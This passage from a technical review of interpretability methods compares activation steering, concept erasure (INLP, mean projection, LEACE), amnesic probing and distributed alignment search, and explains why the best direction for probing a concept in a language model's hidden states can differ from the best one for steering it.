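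A study can also measure each direction at several doses and estimate its effect at a common level of KL divergence. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses six doses, then repeats the comparison at KL levels from a quarter to four times the original to check whether the ranking of directions depends on the arbitrary choice of level. However, it measures side effects only at the next token of neutral sentences, so it would miss damage that builds up over a long response.

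Raj instead accepted a dose if accuracy on three benchmarks of general ability fell by no more than a set limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, after allowing for statistical uncertainty. With the 1-point limit, 32 of the 56 combinations of model, behavior and steering direction had no usable dose. Of the other 24, only 9 still worked and stayed within the limit on new questions. This rose to 40 of 55 with the 3-point limit and 43 of 56 with the 5-point limit. The test itself may explain part of the difference, since it is hard to rule out a 1-point loss with a limited number of questions.

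Steering that stays within a budget can still do other damage. At the doses Raj chose for the 3-point budget, accuracy on a set of 64 math problems fell by an average of 10 points, though only 14 of the 56 individual results showed a clear drop. Steering also rarely changes only the intended behavior, according to *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), which measured how steering for each of 67 behaviors affected the others in three models.

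### Random directions and shuffled labels

Even when the size of the intervention is fixed, a change in behavior may not be specific to the concept. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment with random directions or with directions computed from shuffled labels. In Raj's study, the chosen interventions shifted the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points. Random directions of the same length, random directions with the same KL divergence, and directions from shuffled labels all had average effects near zero.

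Luo and colleagues found a larger effect of random directions. They steered Qwen3-14B away from agreeing with users' mistakes, which changed the answer margin by 4.23. At the same KL divergence, random directions changed it by an average of 1.12, or 26.5% as much. A random direction is as likely to point toward agreement as away from it, so the average change would be zero if the effect depended only on which way the direction pointed. The nonzero average suggests that disturbing this model in almost any direction made it agree with the user less. Raj's averages could hide such an effect because they combine steering toward a behavior with steering away from it, and a general shift would add to one effect and subtract from the other.

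Shuffled labels have a less obvious weakness. To shuffle a mean difference, researchers randomly reverse the sign of each pair's difference before averaging. If the differences lie mostly along one line, the result often lies close to that line too, pointing one way or the other. Luo and colleagues predict how closely the shuffled directions stay aligned with the real one from

A = rms(d_i · u) / rms(‖d_i‖),

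where d_i is the difference for pair i, u is the direction of the real mean difference, and rms is the square root of the average square. A is close to 1 if the pairs nearly all lie along the same line. It does not automatically shrink when researchers add more pairs.

In the Qwen model, A was 0.61, and a quarter of the 320 shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. Four had a larger effect than the real direction, all with cosines above 0.8. A real direction can therefore have a smaller effect than some shuffled ones because they are nearly identical to it. Averaging over shuffles doesn't solve this, since those that point along the real direction and those that point against it tend to cancel.

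A strong steering effect also does not show that a direction is unique. Luo and colleagues grouped 960 control directions by their cosine with the real direction. Those with a cosine near 0.3 had 73% of its effect, and those near 0.7 had 91%. Random directions are nearly at right angles to the real one, so many directions that differ considerably from it would also outperform them. These results come from one behavior at one layer of one model.

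Another check uses cases where the concept and a simpler explanation predict different results. Luo and colleagues tested their directions on 64 facts, once with a user who had the fact wrong and once with a user who had it right. They compared scores in two models, using two ways of scoring answers. Steering improved the score in all four comparisons when the user was wrong, but lowered it in three of them when the user was right. This looks more like a tendency to oppose the user than a correction of factual errors.

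### How often steering fails

Braun and colleagues tested steering on 36 datasets about a model's behavior and personality. Steering worked on average, but it moved the answer margin in the wrong direction for about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. It worked best when the differences for individual pairs pointed in similar directions and when the two classes were well separated along the mean difference. The form of the prompts used to compute the vector mattered less. No form clearly outperformed the others, even though some produced vectors whose cosine similarity to each other was only 0.07.

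*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts steering failures by likely cause. In the most common type, which made up 30–90% of failures across the groups studied, the prompt's hidden state points against the steering direction from the start. The paper attributes this to the model not representing the concept for those prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests other causes, such as directions mixed with unrelated features or prompts that need different amounts of steering. Adding a single vector to every prompt can't account for such differences between them.

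Other methods that change a model's computation without retraining it have similar problems. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) tested three such methods on up to 36 models. One of them, DoLa, tries to make answers more factual by comparing next-token probabilities from different layers. On a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, it raised the accuracy of the original Llama 7B from 26% to 32%. But of the ten models tested, only two improved, five stayed the same and three got worse. DoLa adds no concept direction, so this is indirect evidence about steering, but it shows that results from one family of models may not hold for others.

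Success on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to free text. Raj had another model rate responses from 0 to 4 for how strongly they showed each behavior. For agreeing with the user, the average was 1.35 with steering against it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with steering toward it. For making things up, steering in either direction raised the average from 1.86 to about 2.08. Steering can also change the length of a response, which may affect the ratings. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method for increasing compassion lengthened responses from about 360 to 1,000 tokens at high strength.

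Failing to steer a model with a concept vector is weak evidence that the model does not use the concept, because the layer, steering strength or vector may be wrong. Successful steering shows that the model responds to the added vector, but not that it normally uses the same direction when it answers.

### Removing a direction

Removing a direction tests more directly whether the model needs it. If the model relies on u to answer, giving every input the same value along u should make its answers worse. The formula in the first table sets this value to 0, but 0 may be an unusual value for the model, so some researchers use the average instead.

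Projecting out a probe's direction does not necessarily erase the concept. In the six-statement example, removing u = (0.6, 0.8) leaves one remaining direction, (0.8, −0.6). The true statements have values of 3, 2 and 0.5 along it, and the false ones have values of −1, 0 and −1. A new probe with a threshold of 0.25 classifies all six correctly, whereas the original probe made two mistakes.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) fits a linear probe, projects out the directions the probe uses, and repeats on what remains until a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label. This can remove hundreds of directions, which can destroy other information.

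Mean projection instead removes the differences between class averages. For each class i, it projects out w_i = μ_i − μ_rest, where μ_i is the average of class i and μ_rest is the average of all the other classes. A two-class concept needs only one direction. Once the class averages are equal, a logistic probe fitted to the same hidden states can do no better than assign every example the same probability.

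LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) also makes the averages coincide, but it changes the hidden states as little as possible. For two classes, with mean difference δ, overall average μ and covariance matrix Σ (which describes how the numbers in h vary together), the formula is

h′ = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

The fraction estimates how much of the mean difference is present in h, and the formula subtracts that amount. Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which hidden states vary widely for other reasons. Like the other methods, LEACE removes only what a linear probe could use, so information about the concept that is encoded nonlinearly may remain.

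### Amnesic probing and its re-run

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test whether a model needs the information that probes can find. They studied BERT, an early language model with 768 numbers in each hidden state. After removing a grammatical property from the final hidden states, they measured how often BERT could still identify the word at each position, which it did about 94% of the time before the removal. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

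| Property | Most common label (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
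| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could predict where phrases start and end far better than chance, yet removing this information did not reduce word-prediction accuracy. Across the six properties, the correlation between probe accuracy and importance for the task was only about 0.09. Six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well, but phrase boundaries clearly show that a probe can detect information the model does not need for this task. The result depends on the task, because removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point when Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict.

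The results for grammatical relations are much harder to interpret because INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties. Each cell in the next table gives word accuracy after removing the property, then after removing the same number of random directions.

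| Method | Grammatical relation (%) | Part of speech, fine (%) | Part of speech, coarse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so these results give no evidence that BERT used those two properties. Mean projection and LEACE removed only 12 to 45 directions and did much less damage, but removing random directions did hardly any. Grammatical relations had seemed the most important property in 2020, but fine-grained parts of speech came first with the more precise methods.

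Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final step. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered to 97% after mean projection but only 87% after INLP, which suggests that INLP had removed more than the property. They did not repeat the experiment for phrase boundaries.

### Why a concept can survive removal

In the earlier example, two numbers in the hidden state, a and b, each equal 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. If the model answers "True" when a + b is positive, setting a to 0 would flip no answers, because b alone still gives the right one, even though a contributed half of the total. The answer margin would shrink by half, which would show a's contribution. But if later layers respond only to the sign of the total, the margin would also stay the same.

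A language model can hold copies of a concept in several places. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studies how a model's answer to one question influences its next answer. In 19 models, removing one direction at every token position left at most 15% of this influence. Removing it only at the first answer's token left 16–88%, because some of the information had already reached later positions.

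Later layers can write a removed direction back into the hidden state, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removes the direction at all 80 layers of a model. The number of responses with an unwanted behavior fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one test set, and from 23 to 5 in a second set. Removing a random direction had almost no effect. The remaining behavior may depend on other directions.

A concept sometimes takes up more than one direction. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tests Ouro, a model that passes its hidden states through the same layers several times. Removing one concept direction left all 42 answers intact, while removing ten directions during a single pass left only 6 intact. Removing ten directions for random tokens left at least 87% of answers intact, so the number of directions removed does not alone explain the difference.

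Removal can also give a false positive. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) examines models that researchers had deliberately damaged to produce impaired language. Removing a direction associated with the impairment stopped it, but also disrupted the language of the undamaged models and turned some of the damaged models' answers into scrambled text. Stopping the impairment therefore does not establish that the damage worked through that direction.

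Subtracting a direction can have the opposite effect from what researchers expect. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a small model at a stage of training when it chose the right name in a sentence only 31.7% of the time, well below chance. A probe found a direction that showed whether a name had already appeared, which seemed a possible cause of the errors. Subtracting this direction lowered accuracy further, to 23.0% when the largest amount was subtracted, while control directions had little effect. The direction therefore influenced the model's choices but did not cause the errors in the proposed way.

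### Swapping values between two inputs

An interchange tests a more specific prediction. Researchers run the model on two inputs, the base and the source, and replace part of the base's hidden state with the same part from the source. If that part represents a particular variable, the model's answer to the base input should change as though only that variable had changed.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates swapping with addition. The base is 27 + 64 = 91, where the ones digits add up to more than 9, so the calculation carries a 1. The source is 18 + 11 = 29, which carries nothing. If researchers replace only the part of the base that represents the carry with the same part from the source, the model should answer 81. A general disruption would be unlikely to produce this answer, and the swapped value is one that the model computed itself.

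Researchers usually do not know which part of the hidden state to swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it from the results of the swaps. In the standard version, k directions of length 1, all at right angles to each other, form the columns of a matrix R, and the swap is

h′ = h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base).

DAS starts with arbitrary directions, performs swaps on many pairs, compares the model's answers with the predicted ones, and adjusts R to reduce the errors. Researchers then test the learned directions on new pairs. Unlike a probe, DAS looks for directions that change the answer rather than ones that merely separate the inputs.

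### Parasite features

Sutter and colleagues argue that DAS can succeed by creating a connection that the model does not normally use. Their main example is a model that would use "is" after "the man" and "are" after "the woman". English has no such rule, so a competent model should not contain a feature that links the subject's gender to the verb's number.

In a toy example, a hidden state has two numbers. The first is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and no later layer uses it. The second controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are". "The man" and "the woman" are both singular, so their states are (−1, −1) and (1, −1). Swapping the first number between these states has no effect on the verb. Swapping the second has no effect either, even though it controls the verb, because it is −1 in both states.

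Now suppose that DAS chooses the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. With "the man" as the base and "the woman" as the source, the swap moves the base to (0, 0), right at the point where the verb would become plural. The difference in gender has moved the number that controls the verb. A more flexible version of DAS can use one direction w to detect the difference and another direction v to make the change:

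h′ = h_base + [w · (h_source − h_base)]v, with w · v = 1.

If w = (1, 0.5) and v = (0, 2), the base moves to (−1, 3), and the model outputs "are". The swap works, although gender has no effect on the verb when the model runs normally.

Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They proved that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs, another controls the output, and the groups are far enough apart. They proved a similar result, under stricter conditions, for standard DAS, which only rotates the hidden states. In experiments, a slightly more flexible form of DAS found the false gender rule in Pythia-1B and a supposed carry feature in Llama-3.1-8B. Plain rotation worked less well in both cases.

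The carry feature is the more worrying example, because researchers had considered it a plausible part of how the model adds. Sutter and colleagues moved hidden states across the two-dimensional space that DAS had found. One direction separated sums that carry from sums that don't, and moving along a direction at right angles to it changed the answers by 10. Removing both dimensions lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1%. The swap could therefore control the answer through dimensions that were hardly necessary for addition. The researchers acknowledge that the model might have compensated for the removal, so the evidence is strong but not conclusive.

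The objection builds on an earlier dispute. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that a swap can produce an illusory result by combining a direction that later layers ignore with one that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. Sutter and colleagues base their objection on whether the two directions are causally related in the model. This criterion does not reject every swap that involves an ignored direction, but it requires evidence beyond the swap's success. For example, Sutter and colleagues found that in real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. In the false cases, all the original inputs lay in a region where the output did not change.

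### One truth direction, three tests

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, applied all three methods to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They gave 11 models correct and incorrect answers and fitted probes to the hidden state at the last token. The probes reached AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.97.

For the steering test, they fitted a direction on 200 questions and added it at every token position while models wrote answers to the other 617. One unit of dose was 5% of the average length of a hidden state, and doses ranged from −5 to 5. In Qwen2-7B, the error rate was 56% without steering, 61% at a dose of −5 and 52% at a dose of 5. The table shows the reduction in error rate from the lowest dose to the highest, in percentage points. The orthogonal control is a random direction with any part along the truth direction removed.

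| Model | Truth direction | Random direction | Orthogonal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The evidence is good for the two Qwen models but weak for Gemma, where the controls changed the error rate as much as the truth direction did, though with the opposite sign. The two controls are also less independent than they appear, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is already almost at right angles to the truth direction, and removing the remaining overlap hardly changes it. Differences of about a point between the controls give a rough idea of the noise. Cho and colleagues matched the vectors by length rather than by the KL divergence they produced. They scored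 an answer by whether it shared more words with the correct reference answers or the incorrect ones, which is a crude measure of truth.

For erasure, Cho and colleagues used a method that searches for the one direction whose removal hurts a probe most. Removing it lowered the AUROC from 0.77–0.94 to about 0.5 in all five models tested. INLP was less effective, with AUROCs of 0.58–0.75 after 32 rounds. They conclude that the direction is necessary for detecting correctness. But they tested this on a classifier applied to stored hidden states, not on the models' own answers. If erasure works as intended, a linear probe must fail, so the result does not show that the models need the direction.

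They also ran DAS on stored hidden states, swapping k dimensions between correct and incorrect answers and training the method to flip a classifier's prediction. The table shows the resulting AUROCs.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 8 | k = 16 | k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.751 | 0.741 | 0.762 | 0.748 | 0.750 | 0.735 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.779 | 0.739 | 0.754 | 0.750 |
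| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.941 | 0.938 | 0.943 | 0.935 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.924 | 0.927 | 0.919 | 0.914 | 0.917 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.909 | 0.916 | 0.915 | 0.912 | 0.903 | 0.894 |

The best value of k was never above 5, which Cho and colleagues interpret as an upper limit on the number of dimensions that carry the causal effect. However, one dimension did almost as well as the best number in every model. The largest difference in AUROC was 0.011, while the AUROCs of similar classifiers in the study typically varied by 0.01 to 0.04 between test splits. A few dimensions therefore seem to be enough for the classifier, but the differences are too small to show whether five are better than one.

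Cho and colleagues argue that the three methods provide different kinds of evidence. Steering shows that adding one direction affects the output, but not how many dimensions the model uses to represent the concept. Erasure doesn't show this either, because removing one direction is enough to stop a linear probe from detecting any two-class concept, even if the model uses eight dimensions to represent it. DAS is the only one of the three that explicitly varies the number of dimensions.

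This argument is sound, but only the steering experiment measured the models' own answers. The researchers would have to remove the direction while the models write, and check whether the error rate rises, to test whether it is necessary. To test the number of dimensions, they would have to perform the swaps in the running models and check for parasite features.

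## Why the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best one for changing answers

A probe's weights specify how to combine the numbers in a hidden state to predict a label. Steering requires changing the hidden state in a way that alters what the later layers compute. Researchers often use one direction for both purposes, but a direction can detect a concept well partly because it cancels noise, which does nothing to change an answer.

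### Canceling noise

Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, a and b. On average, a is 1 higher for true statements than for false ones, while b has the same average for both, so the mean difference is (1, 0). Within each class, a and b both have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8, so when a is unusually high for a reason unrelated to truth, b is usually high too.

By itself, b carries no information about truth, but it helps estimate how much of a is noise. Subtracting 0.8b from a leaves the gap between the class averages at 1 and reduces the variance within each class from 1 to 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36.

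The Fisher discriminant finds this combination automatically. If δ is the mean difference and Σ_W is the covariance matrix within the classes, the formula is

w = Σ_W⁻¹ δ.

In the example, w is proportional to (1, −0.8). This direction gives the largest possible value of

d = (w · δ) / √(wᵀΣ_W w),

which is the gap between the class averages divided by the standard deviation within a class. If both classes have normal distributions with the same covariance, the AUROC equals Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and no other score can have a higher one. The mean difference has d = 1 and an AUROC of 0.76, while the discriminant has d = 1/0.6 = 1.67 and an AUROC of 0.88.

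The discriminant tilts toward the direction in which the hidden states vary least. Their variance is largest along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2, where it is 1.8, and smallest along (1, −1)/√2, where it is 0.2. The mean difference has equal components along both diagonals. Multiplying it by Σ_W⁻¹ divides each component by the variance along that diagonal, so the component along (1, −1)/√2 becomes nine times as large as the other.

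### From weights back to the mean difference

Brain researchers met this problem before language model researchers did. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe an example with two measurement channels. One records a brain signal mixed with a distractor such as the heartbeat, and the other records only the distractor. The best classifier subtracts the distractor, so its weights are 1 and −1. Anyone who took these weights as a map of the brain signal would wrongly conclude that both channels contain it.

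In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the best classifier gives the uninformative channel twice as much weight as the informative one, even though the uninformative channel has a correlation of 0.04 with the class label and the informative one 0.83. Combining the channels this way raises the correlation to 0.92. They warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

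They therefore distinguish a filter, which extracts a signal from the measurements, from an activation pattern, which describes how the measurements change with the signal. For a single linear probe w, the activation pattern is proportional to Σ_h w, where Σ_h is the covariance of all the hidden states, with both classes pooled. If half of the statements in the two-number example are true, pooling the classes raises the variance of a to 1.25 and leaves the other entries of the matrix unchanged. Then

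Σ_h (1, −0.8) = (1.25 − 0.64, 0.8 − 0.8) = (0.61, 0),

which points along the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker, in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, give the general result for the Fisher discriminant:

Σ_h w = [1 + π(1 − π) δᵀΣ_W⁻¹δ] δ

Here π is the share of examples in the positive class. The expression in brackets is a single number, so the activation pattern of the discriminant always points along δ.

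### What a push changes

Suppose the later layers compute the evidence for answering "True" as r · h, where h is the hidden state and r is a fixed readout direction. Adding a vector v of length 1 to h changes the evidence by r · v. The next table shows this change for three possible readouts. The table also includes two directions between the discriminant and the mean difference, found by adding a constant λ to both variances before inverting the covariance matrix.

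| Direction of the push | AUROC as a probe | Readout along (1, 0) | Readout along (1, 1)/√2 | Readout along (1, −0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminant, (1, −0.8) | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| λ = 1, (1, −0.4) | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| λ = 10, (1, −0.07) | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Mean difference, (1, 0) | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

If the readout depends only on a, part of a push along the discriminant goes into changing b, which has no effect on the readout. If the readout adds a and b, lowering b cancels most of the effect of raising a, and the discriminant has less than a sixth of the mean difference's effect. But if the later layers cancel noise the same way the discriminant does, the discriminant steers better than the mean difference.

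The algebra therefore doesn't establish that the mean difference δ is the best steering direction, but δ does have one advantage over the discriminant when the readout is unknown. Adding all of δ changes any linear readout r by r · δ, which is exactly how much that readout differs on average between true and false statements, while adding the discriminant isn't guaranteed to produce that change.

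Holding side effects fixed leads to a similar conclusion. The small-dose formula from Luo and colleagues then makes the effect of steering proportional to (v · g)/√(vᵀFv), where g is the direction that changes the behavior fastest and F measures how strongly each direction disturbs the model's predictions. The formula for d has the same form, so F⁻¹g maximizes this ratio just as Σ_W⁻¹δ maximizes d. But δ and Σ_W describe how hidden states differ between and within the classes, whereas g and F describe how later layers respond to a change, so the two solutions can coincide but need not.

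### Moving from the discriminant to the mean difference

Earlier comparisons of probing and steering mostly used two directions, a trained probe and the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker instead tested a whole series of directions between the Fisher discriminant and the mean difference:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ δ

As λ grows, the covariance has less effect on w_λ, which turns toward the mean difference. Some regularization was necessary because the researchers had fewer examples than there are numbers in a hidden state, so Σ_W had no inverse. They measured λ in units of τ, the within-class variance averaged over the numbers in the hidden state. They tested 13 values from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, along with the mean difference.

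The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, each at a layer slightly before the middle. For truthfulness, they fitted directions on half of the TruthfulQA questions and tested them on the other half. They measured steering by the change in the answer margin, which is the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the most probable false one. For sentiment, they fitted directions on 1,000 Yelp reviews and tested them on another 1,000. They gave the model the opening of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and measured how much steering changed the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones. They compared all directions with the side effect on neutral sentences held equal.

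In all six combinations of model and concept, probing worked best near λ = τ, with AUROCs of 0.96–0.98. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is closer to the mean difference. The table gives the steering effect of some of these directions as a multiple of the mean difference's effect.

| Concept and model | Best AUROC | λ = τ | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ | λ = τ, matched texts |
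|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.960 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.961 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.968 | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.981 | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.966 | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.978 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 | 0.54 |

For truthfulness, the best probe had 21–64% of the mean difference's effect. No direction in the series clearly beat the mean difference. When Sadeghi and Becker chose the best steering direction on one set of held-out questions and tested it on another, the largest gain was 9.6%, short of the 10% they had required in advance.

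The sentiment results were less clear. The best sentiment probe (at 3τ in Llama and Qwen, and at τ in Gemma) steered about as well as the mean difference, with 99–111% of its effect. An intermediate direction steered better than both, and its effect on new reviews was 27–56% larger than that of the mean difference.

Much of this exception came from a mismatch between the texts. The researchers had fitted the probe on the first 120 words of each review, but the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the added phrase. When they fitted and tested the probe on the steering prompts themselves, the effect of the direction at λ = τ fell to 22–54% of the mean difference's effect. The advantage of an intermediate direction disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank from 56% to 31% in Qwen. Matching also shortened the texts, which made the probes slightly less accurate, so these changes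 may not come only from removing the mismatch.

The truthfulness result for Gemma changed when the researchers matched the texts by removing an instruction that had appeared only in the steering prompt. The direction at λ = τ then steered 1.3 times as strongly as the mean difference, mainly because the mean difference's effect on the answer margin had fallen from 0.56 to 0.19. The best steering directions still lay closer to the mean difference than the best probes did. This ordering held in all six combinations with matched texts, so it is better supported than any particular percentage.

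### How general the separation is

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, using fewer values of λ. For each combination of layer, model and concept, they found the range of directions within one standard error of the best for probing, and the equivalent range for steering. The steering range lay further toward the mean difference in 59 of the 60 combinations, although the two ranges overlapped in four of these. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where steering along the mean difference didn't move answers toward the truth.

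The sweep also shows that good detection does not guarantee that any direction in the series will steer well. At layer 28 of Llama, the best truthfulness probe still had an AUROC of 0.937, but the mean difference changed the answer margin by only 0.011, compared with 0.455 at layer 10. The side-effect budgets differed between layers, so the effects aren't strictly comparable, but the drop is very large. It may be because the model has already done most of the computation that depends on this information by layer 28.

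A direction can also detect a concept poorly and still change answers. Gemma's mean difference had an AUROC of only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, yet it steered both. In the two-number example, this would happen if the number *a* varied far more within each class. A gap of 1 between the averages would then be hard to detect in a single statement, but changing *a* would still move the readout.

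A simple calculation accounts for much of the pattern. If a push affects behavior only through its component along the mean difference, δ, then the effect of w_λ should depend on its cosine with δ and on how hard one can push before reaching the side-effect limit. At λ = τ, the cosine was 0.25–0.46, and the limit allowed a push 1.3–1.5 times as hard as one along δ. For truthfulness, this predicts 38% of the mean difference's effect in Llama and 33% in Qwen; the measured values were 21% and 25%. Over the whole series, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was at least 0.91 in every combination. The prediction was too low for sentiment in Llama and Qwen, so other components of the push must have contributed.

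Rotating the hidden state toward a direction, instead of adding the direction, gave the same ordering in the four combinations where rotation could reach the side-effect limit. With rotation, an intermediate direction was also 1.73 times as effective as the mean difference for truthfulness in Llama. However, this form of rotation was often stronger on the task prompts than on the neutral sentences used to set the limit, and this difference favored the intermediate directions.

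The absolute effects were modest. The mean difference changed the truthfulness margin by 0.33 in Llama and 0.60 in Qwen, which multiplies the odds of the true answer against its strongest rival by about 1.4 and 1.8. Changes of this size may not change which answer the model gives. The probes also came from a formula rather than training, and with so few examples, a trained logistic probe can point in a different direction from any in the series.

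### Probes that put their weight on quiet directions

Weak regularization can produce a much larger gap between detection and influence. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied probes that predict a number instead of a class. They compared ordinary least squares, which minimizes only the prediction error, with ridge regression, which also penalizes large weights. If one describes the hidden states by uncorrelated directions, called principal components, the weight on each direction v is

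w_v = cov(v, f) / (σ_v² + λ/n).

Here f is the number to predict, cov(v, f) is the covariance between f and the hidden state's value along v, σ_v² is the variance of that value, and n is the number of examples. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary least squares.

Even a direction unrelated to f will have some covariance with it by chance, typically about σ_v σ_f/√n. Without a penalty, this gives the direction a weight of about σ_f/(σ_v√n), which grows as the direction's standard deviation σ_v shrinks. With 8,000 examples and σ_f = 1, the weight is about 0.011 for a direction with a standard deviation of 1, but 1.1 for one with a standard deviation of 0.01. A ridge penalty of λ = 10,000 reduces the weight of 1.1 to about 0.0001.

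As λ increases, the ridge regression weights become proportional to the covariance with f, so a direction that varies a lot but is unrelated to f still gets almost no weight. If f has only two values, these covariances are proportional to the mean difference, and ridge regression produces the same series of directions as Sadeghi and Becker's formula, apart from the scale of λ.

Emneby and colleagues tested the probes on Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts of the form "{name} was born in 19", using real people's names. They fitted probes for the person's birth year to the last token of the name at layer 8. Then they swapped the value along the probe's direction between two people and compared the model's predicted decade with the source person's birth decade. They also used DAS, which learns a direction from the results of such swaps.

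| Direction | Probe's squared error | Squared error after swap, in decades² | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The probe errors are for birth years rescaled to have a variance of 1. The ordinary least squares probe fits them best, but swapping along its direction leaves the error at 13.7, the same as making no swap. Swapping along the ridge direction roughly halves that error, and this direction is much closer to the one DAS found. Increasing λ further makes the swaps less effective.

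A test on new data would have exposed part of the problem in Llama. When the researchers held out a fifth of the data, the least squares probe's error was 0.05 on the fitting data and 0.38 on the held-out data, while the ridge probe's error was about 0.28 on both.

This check failed in their other experiment, which used a small four-layer network trained on sequences from a random process with three hidden states. Researchers can calculate each state's exact probability after any sequence, and therefore what the network should predict next. On test sequences, the least squares probe recovered these probabilities with about a tenth of the ridge probe's error. Yet steering with the least squares probe had almost no effect, while steering with the ridge probe changed the predictions mostly as it should. When the least squares probe was fitted to every possible sequence of up to eight tokens,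 92% of its squared weight lay along a single direction in which the network's activations barely varied.

The design exaggerates the contrast because a swap changes the hidden state only as much as the two inputs naturally differ along the chosen direction. In Llama, the standard deviation was about 13 times smaller along the least squares direction than along the ridge direction, so swaps along it changed the hidden state much less. The experiment shows that the natural variation along the least squares direction does not affect the predicted decade, but not what would happen if the changes along both directions had equal length or equal side effects.

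Emneby and colleagues also chose λ by how well the swaps worked, so their ridge probe depended on more than detection. Its closeness to the DAS direction is still informative, because they chose from only about a dozen candidates, each fitted to predict birth years. Researchers usually choose λ by prediction error, which may give too little regularization for steering. In both of Emneby and colleagues' experiments, the error on the fitting data rose steadily with λ, while the swaps improved up to a point. Sadeghi and Becker also found that steering worked best at larger values of λ than probing did.

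### Directions the later layers respond to

A probe can also fail at steering because the later layers are insensitive to its direction. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, separated this cause from two others. They represented each concept by a set of words that express it, and measured the total probability of those words as the next token. For a small push v, the change in this probability is approximately

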